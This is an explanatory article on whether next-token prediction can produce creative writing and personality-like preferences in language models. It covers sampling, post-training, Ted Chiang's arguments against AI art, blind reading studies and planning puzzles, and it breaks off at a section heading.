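# Can next-token prediction account for creative writing and for choices that look like personality?

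## How a language model produces a text, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to write stories, poems and jokes as well as emails and code. People disagree about whether the models make creative choices when they write. Some critics hold that a program that draws one word after another from a list of probabilities has no room for choice. Others point out that the texts show habits that resemble taste or character, and that these habits often differ between models. Much of the disagreement depends on a few facts about how developers train the models and how the models then produce text.

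### Tokens and the training objective

Language models read and write text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. The full list of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most common pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three symbols to five. Applied to a large body of English, the same procedure expands a starting set of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words have their own token.

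Training begins with a large amount of text split up in this way. The blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) uses the example "The cat sat on the mat", which yields a series of exercises. Given "The", the right answer is "cat"; given "The cat", it is "sat"; and so on. For each exercise, the model returns its probabilities, and the training program computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, about 0.7 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this tens of trillions of times. Developers call this stage pre-training and the resulting model a base model.

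*Thinking into the Future* (2026) writes the loss for a whole text as a sum over its positions:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The bar reads "given". Every term in the sum concerns a single token, and this is where the suspicion comes from that such a model can only ever look one word ahead. But the sum has another reading, which comes from the chain rule of probability. The rule states that the probability of a whole sequence equals a product of next-token probabilities:

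P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact and holds for any probability distribution over texts. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the entire text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) explains that each next-token model corresponds to exactly one distribution over whole texts, and that the loss, averaged over the training source, differs only by a constant from a standard measure of the distance between the model's distribution and the source's. The loss is therefore lowest when the model produces whole texts in the same proportions as the source does.

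### Writing forwards what someone composed backwards

Suppose a mystery writer tosses a coin to decide whether the gardener or the cook did it, and only then writes the story. The first page mentions muddy boots if the culprit is the gardener and a floury apron if it is the cook. A next-token model that matches this writer's output perfectly gives "muddy" and "floury" a probability of one half each when it reaches the clue. Once "muddy boots" is on the page, the last word of the story is "gardener" with probability 1. By the chain rule, drawing tokens one at a time from this model yields the same stories in the same proportions as the writer's, even though the writer chose the culprit first and the model names the culprit last.

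Producing a text token by token does not by itself limit what the text can be. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over sequences if it is expressive enough, with sufficient context, memory and computation. The condition is needed because the chain rule guarantees that suitable probabilities exist, but not that a particular network can compute them.

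A well-known objection to next-token prediction is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the objection assumes that only one answer is correct, which is rarely true of a story. And as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, it describes a model that fails to carry out a plan while writing, and such a model may still have learned a good plan.

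Language models also don't have to generate text from left to right, though most deployed systems still do. *Thinking into the Future* stresses that this order is only one of the possible ways to factor the probability of a text. Diffusion language models, which Baptista and colleagues describe as an emerging alternative, start from noise and refine a whole block of text at once.

### Sampling and temperature

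A trained language model outputs probabilities for the next token. To produce text, a program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and draws again, a process called sampling. During sampling, the model predicts from earlier tokens it generated itself, rather than from the true earlier tokens it is given in training.

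Most systems let the operator adjust the probabilities before the model draws a token, most commonly by setting the temperature, T. The model first computes a raw score, u, for each token. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for converting these scores into probabilities, in which each token's probability is proportional to exp(u/T). This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose a story has reached the words "The detective opened the", and only three continuations are possible.

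| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| letter | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| coffin | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so "door", which was six times as likely as "coffin", becomes thirty-six times as likely. A temperature of 2 takes the square root instead, and the ratio falls to about two and a half. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. As it approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token. Raising the temperature adds surprisingly little variety to the stories that current models write.

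Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. If k is 2, it removes "coffin" and divides that word's 0.10 probability between "door" and "letter" in proportion to their own probabilities. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, so it keeps few tokens when one word is nearly certain and more when many words would fit.

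Even in 2019, a language model did not produce decent prose by always picking the likeliest next word. Holtzman and colleagues compared human text with text that GPT-2, a small base model from that year, produced by searching for the most probable continuation. The search produced bland passages that fell into loops; one about stranded whales kept repeating the same sentence about a 50 per cent increase. Human writing, by contrast, often used words to which the model gave low probability. Drawing from the full distribution had the opposite fault and drifted into nonsense, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a real chance of a bad draw. These findings led Holtzman and colleagues to devise nucleus sampling. Current models are far better than GPT-2, and the nonsense has largely gone.

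### Post-training

A base model continues text, which makes it an odd conversational partner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

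All the training that produces this change is called post-training. Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good answers and train it to predict them. The loss is the same as before, but the texts are different. Preference fine-tuning uses preference data, which are pairs or rankings of answers that record which one is better. In the classic version, a second model learns from these data to score answers. The language model then writes complete answers, the second model scores them, and training uses the scores as a reward signal, making high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the second model's score with a check, such as whether a sum is correct.

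When a model is trained with a reward signal, the training program maximises the average score of answers that the model itself writes. There is no correct next token to compare against, because nobody has written the answer in advance. The network still takes the same inputs and returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the only way to make a good answer more likely is to raise the probabilities of its tokens. But the probabilities now mean something different. In a base model, 0.60 for "door" is an estimate of how often "door" would come next in texts like this one. After reinforcement learning, it is just the rate at which the model will write "door", and training may have pushed that rate far from anything in human text. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the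 website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a dirty joke whose most likely last word is a swear word. A model trained not to swear may well be able to predict that word, but will still often end the joke another way.

The term "next-token predictor" therefore accurately describes what a base model is trained to do, but it describes only the form of a finished assistant's output.

### Two views of machine writing

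One view is that what looks like creative choice is only a statistical process. The journalist Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2025 that models write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper criticises this line in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, mainly by pointing to post-training. One of her readers replied with the best short defence of Harper, which is that fine-tuning and the hidden part of the prompt shift the distribution, but the result is still a distribution over next tokens, and nearly all of its information was already in the base model. The claim about the output is consistent with the mathematics, but how much of an assistant's behaviour the base model already contains is an empirical question.

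*What Could the Model Have Said?*, a classroom exercise from the University of Southern California, is built on this view. Students have a small model, TinyLlama, continue the words "A university should". They then click on any word in the result to see the alternatives, substitute one, and get a different sentence from that point on. The exercise teaches that coherence is "an effect of chaining, not evidence of a plan". It does show that the sentence could have gone otherwise, but it is weaker evidence about plans, because a process that involves chance would produce a branching tree of possible texts with or without a plan. In the mystery story, for example, swapping "muddy boots" for "floury apron" also changes the culprit, although the writer whose stories the model reproduces planned every one.

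The rival view is that stable preferences, or something like a personality, shape what a model writes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers and had them carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose. When models could choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, they chose the shorter one more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, with output length held equal. The researchers also had each model write 20 essays on any subject. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 20 models, sorted the 400 essays by tone and labelled 336 of them "contemplative". The most common subjects were memory and attention.

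Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these tendencies, since developers reward models for doing tedious work and gain nothing from essays on stillness. This is suggestive, but without base models for comparison, they could not determine whether the contemplative tendency came from the pre-training text or from some side effect of post-training. The models also share this tendency, so it would not distinguish one model from another. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, did find differences between models. They had nine open-weight models choose repeatedly among flights, restaurants and products, and found that the results depended more on which model was choosing than on how the prompt was worded.

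The two views conflict less than their advocates suggest. A language model's preference can only appear as a difference in the probabilities it assigns to tokens, so showing that the process is statistical does not rule out preferences, and finding a preference is not evidence of anything beyond the probabilities. The remaining dispute is about which description explains more. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and one to give baking advice. Both predict next tokens, so that fact cannot explain why the baseball model is no help with whisking an egg. An explanation has to mention what each model has learned about its subject.

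They also argue that post-training changes what a text predictor is for, much as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for play. Post-training refines the model for answering questions and telling jokes. The argument succeeds against the claim that the model is "just" a text predictor, but it does not show that a preference lies behind any particular sentence, which would take a different kind of evidence.

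### Expression, learning and computation

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: what the next-token objective can express, what a model learns from training on it, and what the trained model computes when it writes.

The chain rule of probability nearly settles what next-token prediction can express. With a large enough network, next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over texts, including the output of a novelist who plans every chapter in advance.

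A model that can express a solution may still be unable to learn it efficiently from data. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper on how simple a next-token predictor can be and still carry out general computation, makes this distinction and adds that better training data cannot help a model that is unable to express the solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle that shows the gap between expressing and learning. Several paths lead out from a central point, exactly one ends at a given goal, and the model must write down that path from the centre outwards. This is easy to do by tracing the path back from the goal. During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier steps, so from the second step onwards it can find the next one by looking up the only connection that leads further out. It learns this shortcut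 and then gets almost no useful signal about the first step, the only one that requires looking ahead. Both types of network in the experiment failed on new puzzles of the same kind. Training the model to predict several tokens at once avoided the problem in some settings. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that story-writing has a similar structure, since an early sentence may depend on a late one, but a puzzle about paths cannot establish that.

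What a trained model computes is a separate question from its training objective, and can't be inferred from that objective alone. Scott Alexander makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Similarly, he argues, training to predict tokens shapes a model without dictating the steps inside it. His example is a study of how Claude, Anthropic's model, decides where to break a line of text, which is plainly a next-token task. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model tracks its position in the line using spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare one length with another. Alexander's comparison with the brain is looser than he makes it sound, but the line-break example doesn't depend on it.

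In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system cannot model some mental capacity just because it can be described as next-token prediction or linear algebra. That description can be true, but whether the system has the capacity depends on what the predictions or the algebra accomplish, and finding out takes experiments. Inferring a capacity from the output alone is also unreliable, since a moving story does not show that the model planned it.

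### Preference and personality without feeling

Researchers tend to define "preference" and "personality" by behaviour, because the words are easily misunderstood when applied to a machine. A preference is a stable tendency to choose one kind of option over another across different wordings and contexts. A personality is a coherent set of such tendencies that distinguishes one model from others. *Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses "disposition" in a similar way, for regularities that are specific to a model and persist when an experimenter repeats the same prompt many times under controlled conditions.

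These definitions depend mostly on stability, which is easy to overestimate. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports on 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options. Some changed their answer when the two options swapped places on the page, most often for time spans of one to five years, so those choices were responses to the layout of the question. Context can matter as much as layout. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million paired choices from five models in five deployment contexts. When the models compared countries, their rankings shifted substantially with the context. Their broad ranking of 50 assorted outcomes mostly held, but the rate at which they would trade one outcome for another did not. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and a model may have a firm preference about one thing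 and only an apparent one about another. These tendencies may also belong less to the model as a whole than to the assistant character it plays, an idea that Anthropic's *The persona selection model* develops into a theory.

Wang and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether a model feels anything when it picks metaphors over alphabetical lists. Their method could not support a position either way, because a record of the model's choices would look the same with or without feeling.

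## The argument that a predictor cannot make artistic choices

Sceptics about machine writing tend to rely on two arguments. The first is that a program that predicts words will write average sentences, so its stories will be dull. Blind reading can test this. The second is that art consists of choices and a predictor does not choose. This argument would apply even to a brilliant story, so blind reading has little bearing on it.

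*Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) in *The New Yorker*, begins with a 1953 Roald Dahl story. In the story, an engineer builds a machine that produces a novel in fifteen minutes while an operator works pedals to regulate the humour and pathos. Chiang argues that the role of choice in art rules out such a machine.

### The average-prose argument

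Laid out in steps, the argument about prose runs as follows.

1. At each point in a text, a language model favours the most probable words.
2. The most probable words are the ones that most writers would have used there.
3. Prose that consists of such words is average prose.
4. Therefore a language model writes average prose.

Chiang argues that a short prompt leaves nearly everything about a story open, so the program has to fill the gaps. One way is to average the choices other writers have made, which he calls "the least interesting choices possible". In *Next Token Prediction Is a Dead End for Creativity*, Olatunji and Sheppard (2025) make a similar argument using the example of battle rap, in which two performers trade improvised insults. They argue that next-token models favour surface coherence over spontaneity, originality and the risks of improvising.

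In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, the journalist Max Read calls this kind of explanation satisfying and concedes it may be true. But he thinks nobody knows whether it is, because nobody has seriously tried to build a model that writes well.

The argument's first step is doubtful because most systems draw tokens at random instead of taking the likeliest. Suppose that at each of 100 points in a story, a model gives an expected word a probability of 0.9 and a surprising word 0.1. The most probable version of the story contains no surprising words, but the chance of drawing it is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A typical draw contains around ten surprising words. The most probable text is therefore very unlike the texts that sampling normally produces. Holtzman and colleagues searched for the most probable text with GPT-2 and found that it was also very unlike human writing.

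The training objective teaches a model how likely each continuation is, rather than an average of them. A program that predicts a number and is scored by squared error does best by giving the mean. But suppose half the ghost stories in a language model's training set end with the narrator dead and half end with a draught from a broken window. The model's loss is lowest when it gives each ending a probability of one half. Sampling then produces one ending or the other, never a compromise between them. A model trained on many writers can therefore, in principle, produce many different kinds of story.

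A model's probabilities depend on the text so far, including the prompt, so a word that is rare in English may be the most likely one in a particular passage. After three paragraphs of a seventeenth-century sermon, for example, "verily" is a reasonable guess for the next word. Chiang anticipates this and says that a program imitating a particular writer produces a highly derivative story. That may be true, but being derivative is a different failure from being average, and next-token prediction can't be the simple reason for both. A user can also ask for a combination with no obvious author to imitate, such as a ghost story in the form of a tax return.

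The historian Dan Cohen makes a version of the argument that is less vulnerable to these objections. He grants that a higher temperature adds variety, but points out that it affects only the output, after the training texts have shaped the probabilities. He argues that good writing comes from good reading, and that writers are choosy about what they read, whereas ChatGPT was trained on more or less everything. This shifts the complaint from prediction to the choice of training text. A prompt can narrow such a model's range, but it is an open question whether it does so as well as years of selective reading.

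The second step also fails for finished assistants, because after reinforcement learning a high probability no longer means that most writers would have used the word. Read puts much of the blame for bland machine prose on this stage, in which companies tune their models to be cautious and inoffensive. He draws on an article by Nathan Lambert, who argues that the obstacle is largely economic because no company will give up performance in mathematics or coding for better prose. Lambert's example is GPT-4.5, a large model with fairly light post-training and slightly better prose. OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and expensive to run. Read compares bland machine prose to the glib, fluent blurbs at the front of magazines, which overworked staff wrote quickly and most readers found good enough.

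Some of the best evidence against averaging comes from criticism of machine prose. Read quotes the essayist Sam Kriss, who asked an OpenAI model for a moving essay about pebbles and counted the word "quiet" ten times in 759 words. Human writers use the word far less often. A model that matched the average would probably not have used it at all, so a pull towards the average did not cause the habit. In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, the critic Henry Oliver (2024) agreed that AI poetry was poor at the time and found this puzzling, given how capable the models were at other things, but he did not accept the nature of the technology as a sufficient explanation.

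The complaint still has some force. When asked for any story at all, models return to the same few, and we would not expect that from sampling alone.

### What readers preferred in blind tests

If machine prose were merely average, readers should prefer stories that literary editors have selected. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested this in a study published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. They took three human-written short stories from literary magazines or collections and paired each with a ChatGPT story on the same theme. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of the six stories. The researchers told each reader, truthfully or not, that the author was a human or an AI, and asked them to rate the story's quality and how absorbing it was. This design separates the effect of the text from the effect of the label, according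 to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*.

Readers rated the ChatGPT stories about 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement than the human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They also gave higher ratings to stories labeled as human-written, whoever had written them. ChatGPT stories that readers believed were written by humans received the highest ratings. An earlier version of the paper, *Bot or not*, reported the same two effects from 1,498 readers.

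In two further experiments, readers saw one story of each kind, without labels, and tried to identify who wrote each one. According to the Russian news report *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026), the 424 readers in one experiment were right about 40 percent of the time, worse than chance, and the 481 in the other were right about 52 percent of the time, no better than chance. Crónica's *Los lectores prefieren las historias creadas con IA* (2026) reports that people who described themselves as experienced with AI did better, but people who described themselves as experienced with fiction did not.

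These results count against the claim that ordinary readers will find machine fiction worse. But although the study had a large sample of readers, it used only three pairs of stories. It can show that readers liked these three ChatGPT stories more than these three human ones, but another three pairs might have given a different result. The stories were also short, and the study did not set out to compare originality or literary craft.

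Weisberg explains the preference by saying that AI writing tends to be clearer, more direct and easier to process. She also said, in press coverage quoted by the forum user Memnochian, that the AI versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human authors left readers to infer them. A critic who values subtlety could therefore accept all of the study's findings and still prefer the human stories.

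The average-prose argument predicts that a model's stories will be dull and will resemble one another. Under this design, a reader sees only one ChatGPT story and so cannot notice the resemblance. Read similarly observes that machine prose in general seems smooth in a short answer but becomes strange in large amounts.

A less formal test found a similar preference when the stories had no author labels. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog, some by AI and some by established authors, and asked readers to rate them and guess their origin. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that 964 people voted and that they rated the AI stories higher on average. The stories were very short, which left a model little room to become incoherent or repeat itself.

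The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that readers enjoyed a text less when they believed AI was involved, even if the words were identical. Researchers there tried to remove this penalty by changing a story's point of view, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced it. Many people evidently care about who made a story as well as how it reads. In his second argument, Chiang tries to explain why they might be right to care.

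### The choice argument

Chiang does not set his argument out formally, but it needs something like these premises:

1. A work of art is the product of a great many choices, small ones as well as large.
2. Choosing a word, in the sense that matters for art, means selecting it because of something one wants to communicate.
3. A language model selects words by their probability and wants to communicate nothing.
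4. A person who writes a short prompt makes only the few choices that the prompt contains.
5. Therefore nobody has made most of the choices in a machine-written story, and it is not art.

Chiang supports the first premise with a rough count. He says a story of ten thousand words requires something like ten thousand choices, while a prompt of a hundred words contains about a hundred. He insists that the small choices matter. He doubts that a good thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that had the same meaning.

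The argument depends mostly on its second premise. A model assigns probabilities to thousands of possible tokens and the program picks one, and without that premise the selection might well count as a choice. Chiang's own point is about language, which he says requires an intention to communicate. A phone's autocomplete suggests words without trying to tell anyone anything, and he thinks ChatGPT differs from it only in coherence. He compares people who see intention in its sentences to birds that mistake the spots on a butterfly's wings for a predator's eyes.

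Chiang is more flexible about the fourth premise than his title suggests. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising his prompts, to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. Chiang treats this as a serious use of the tool. He also allows that someone who typed a hundred thousand words of instructions to get a novel made of a different hundred thousand words might deserve to be called its author. But he doubts that companies want to sell such a product, since generative AI is attractive because it gives back much more than the user puts in. In an interview with TU Dresden, he calls this a "dilution of intention".

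Counting words is a crude way to measure choices, though. Someone who reads fifty drafts and rejects forty-nine may make many choices while typing very little. So Chiang's argument about the user is strongest when the user accepts the first draft, and it weakens as the user selects and revises more. Read expects that if machine writing ever becomes great, people will credit the person who prompted it, and perhaps the model's developers.

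Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, also accepts that AI can be involved in real art, while denying that it is revolutionary. But these replies concern people who use models and don't address the third premise, which is about the model itself.

Olatunji and Sheppard reach a conclusion close to Chiang's for a different reason. They treat creativity as an exchange between participants and argue that a predictive system cannot truly take part in an adversarial or emotional one. A battle rapper, for example, has to answer a particular opponent and can be humiliated in front of a crowd. Their alternative, described in *Battle Rap as a Framework for Human-Machine Co-Creation* (Olatunji, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), gives the AI the smaller role of critic. The AI gives feedback on rhyme complexity, coherence and style, while a human performer improvises the rap and takes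 the risks.

### Training and thinking as different levels

The third premise is an inference from how a model works to what it lacks. Scott Alexander argued against this inference on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in February 2026, by distinguishing how training shapes a model from what the model then computes. He calls the mistake a confusion of levels, and his full argument compares a language model with the human brain at four levels.

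| Level | Human being | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| How it learns | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What it learns | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | A model of the world, and similar methods |
| How the machinery carries this out | Ring-shaped patterns of activity in brain cells that track location | Spiral-shaped curves that track position in a line of text |

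The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, such as a native language or what their mother's face looks like, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience. AI companies faced a similar problem and solved it similarly, by building programs that learn.

For the second level, Alexander relies on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Someone who knows that tigers pounce will better predict what happens next when they meet one. By the same process, a child learns addition partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". The child ends up learning addition itself, and doing a sum later doesn't feel like predicting a teacher. Alexander concludes that if people call the child's arithmetic real thinking, they can't dismiss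 a model's arithmetic just because it also came from prediction.

Optimisation can produce behaviour that works against the criterion it optimised for. Alexander mentions a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction.

The fourth level gives him his most concrete evidence, the research on line breaks in Claude. He explains why the model ended up using a six-dimensional spiral to track how many characters it has already written on a line. A separate internal signal for every possible count would be wasteful, since a line of 100 characters would need 100 signals. The model could instead use a single signal that grows with the count, but it could not read that signal precisely enough or easily compare it with the length of the line. The spiral is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts close together but still distinguishable.

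Alexander has a good answer to the inference that a model has no plan, or no grasp of its subject, simply because it learned by predicting tokens. His answer removes one of the grounds for Chiang's third premise but does not show that the premise is false.

### What the reply about levels leaves open

Alexander describes predictive coding as a close but inexact counterpart of next-token prediction, and admits that his comparison with evolution mixes up two of his levels. For creative writing, the most important difference is in how the output is produced. When a base model writes "coffin", it draws the word from its forecast of what a writer would put there. A novelist's brain may also learn by prediction, but on Alexander's account it predicts sights, sounds and other sensations, and the novel is not a random draw from those predictions. A base model therefore writes by prediction as well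 as learning by it, which is the difference from a novelist that Chiang's argument needs.

Post-training narrows the gap by making some words more likely because complete answers containing them scored highly. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, who generally agrees with Alexander, makes a similar distinction. He writes that a base model has no goals of its own, while a chat model behaves as if it had the goals that its post-training and prompt impose. A ghostwriter also works towards someone else's goal and still chooses the words, so the fact that a chat model's goals are imposed doesn't rule out that it makes choices.

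Another reply is that human writers have a life outside the text. Chiang compares art to an apology. Millions of people have said "I'm sorry", but the words still mean something when a particular person says them sincerely, because of who is speaking and what happened. Kriss makes a related claim about technique. He argues that no AI could have written Virginia Woolf's description of a bay as a great plateful of blue water in *To the Lighthouse*, because none has ever looked out over a wide view or sat down hungry to a full plate. He thinks models without such experience attach sensory words to abstractions, writing, for example, that sorrow tastes of metal.

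Kriss's claim about technique is partly testable, and Read doubts it. Read suggests that models attach tastes to emotions because this is an easy way to impress people who read quickly, and post-training rewards such effects. If he is right, different post-training might remove the habit even though the model still could not taste anything.

Chiang's point about apologies is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the words. An apology that autocomplete produced and nobody meant would be defective even if it matched a sincere one word for word. If stories are like apologies in this respect, a machine-written story lacks something that better prose couldn't supply. But people value many stories for the plot or the sentences without knowing anything about the author, so the comparison fits a memoir much better than a detective story.

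The most direct objection to Alexander is that a mechanism can be complicated without making choices. The line-break mechanism computes whether the next word fits, as a typesetting program does. To show that a model chose a word for its effect, a researcher would need evidence that the model represented the effect in advance and that this representation influenced the word. The reply about levels allows for such evidence but doesn't provide any.

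### Evidence that could change a sceptic's mind

Gilestro's main criticism of some sceptics is that no evidence could change their minds. He says they start out convinced that some kind of being lacks an ability, and when it behaves in a way that would normally count as evidence of that ability, they tend to reclassify the behaviour as mere imitation.

One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished neoclassical poetry while still in her teens. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her to determine whether she could have written it, and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson nevertheless wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". He could hold this view whatever she wrote, because he had decided the matter on other grounds. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the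 form of the reasoning, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no counterpart in disputes about software.

Jefferson's conviction rested on prejudice, whereas people know a good deal about how developers build language models. Gilestro accepts this knowledge as legitimate evidence but objects when people use it to dismiss all other evidence.

To separate reasonable doubt from the trap, he asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving and to say at what point they would concede. Before the results come in, they must state a criterion that a test could measure and that applies equally to humans and animals.

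The average-prose argument does well by this standard. It implies that stories will be dull and uniform, and studies like Sears and Weisberg's can count against at least the dullness. Olatunji and Sheppard's claim about battle rap does less well because it depends so much on the word "truly". If a crowd could not tell a machine's replies from a rapper's and found them just as cutting, it is unclear whether Olatunji and Sheppard would accept that as a true exchange.

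Gilestro's charge applies to only part of Chiang's essay. Chiang gives a measurable criterion for intelligence, which is how quickly a system learns a new skill. He doesn't reserve it for humans, since he cites rats that learned to drive small vehicles in twenty-four practice sessions. He also grants that a dog can communicate that it is happy to see someone. But the charge does apply to his claim that ChatGPT "feels nothing and desires nothing", because he gives no test that a model could pass or fail. That claim is the third premise, and the choice argument depends on it.

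Gilestro is writing about intelligence, however, while Chiang is partly proposing a definition of art, which does not have to be falsifiable. If art is by definition communication from someone with a life of their own, machine-written stories are not art as long as models have no such life, and blind tests are irrelevant. But this definition does not describe what a model can write or how it produces a sentence.

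A sceptic who wants to make a claim about the model could say in advance what would count as choosing a word. For example, the model might count as choosing a word if it represents an intended effect before writing the word, and if changing that representation changes the word. Human writers would meet this criterion, and experiments on planned rhymes have tested something close to it. Chiang could still reply that planning without anything to communicate is not choosing, but he would then have to explain how anyone could tell the difference.

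## Wordplay tasks that test what next-token training can learn

Writing a pun requires planning. In the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the writer has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question, since there is no reason to ask about shoes and spies together unless some word connects them. A model that learns from jokes is trained only on the finished text, in reading order, and nothing in that text shows which word the writer thought of first.

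*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well next-token training teaches a model to produce text of this kind. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and is the most direct test so far of how the training objective affects creative tasks. It extends the argument behind Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, which has one right answer, to tasks with many right answers.

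Nagarajan and colleagues replaced jokes with small puzzles about networks, written in arbitrary symbols instead of words, so that a program could check every answer. Real jokes would make a poor test because people disagree about which ones are funny, and nobody can be sure that a joke is new to a model trained on most of the internet.

### Two kinds of creativity, four puzzles

The puzzles are based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity. Combinational creativity means making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, as in puns, analogies and some scientific discoveries. It requires searching a large memory for connections. Exploratory creativity means making new patterns that obey a set of rules, as in designing a logic puzzle or plotting a mystery. It requires less knowledge, but all the parts have to fit together. Nagarajan and colleagues leave out Boden's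 third kind, transformative creativity.

| Task | Kind of creativity | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Combinational | Two children of the same parent, then the parent |
| Triangle discovery | Combinational | Three points in a memorised network that all connect to one another |
| Circle construction | Exploratory | A shuffled list of connections that forms one closed loop |
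| Line construction | Exploratory | A shuffled list of connections that forms one unbroken line |

Sibling discovery is an abstract version of the spy joke. A hidden network links each "parent" to many "children", and each training example lists two children followed by their parent, just as "shoes" and "spies" come before "sneakers". The model has to learn the links from these examples alone, store them in its parameters, and then write new trios. Triangle discovery is harder because all three connections between the points have to exist. The model learns a network of 999 points from examples of single connections and of triangles, and then has to find triangles that were not among the examples.

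The construction tasks don't require the model to memorise a network. For a loop of three points, the model might write the pairs 4–7, 2–4, 7–2, which a reader can rearrange into 2–4, 4–7, 7–2. The loops in the main experiments have nine points. Two lists count as the same answer if the same rearrangement puts both in order, even when their symbols differ, just as renaming the characters in a mystery doesn't make it a new one.

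To score a model, the researchers have it write many answers independently (1,024 in the experiments with their largest model) and compute

score = (number of different answers that are correct and absent from the training data) ÷ (number of answers written)

A model's score falls when it writes nonsense, copies training examples or keeps repeating one good answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes eight trios. Three break the rules, two copy training examples and one repeats an earlier answer, so the model scores two out of eight, or 0.25. Nagarajan and colleagues call this measure "algorithmic creativity" because it covers only the computational side of creativity.

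### Why the last word teaches the model so little

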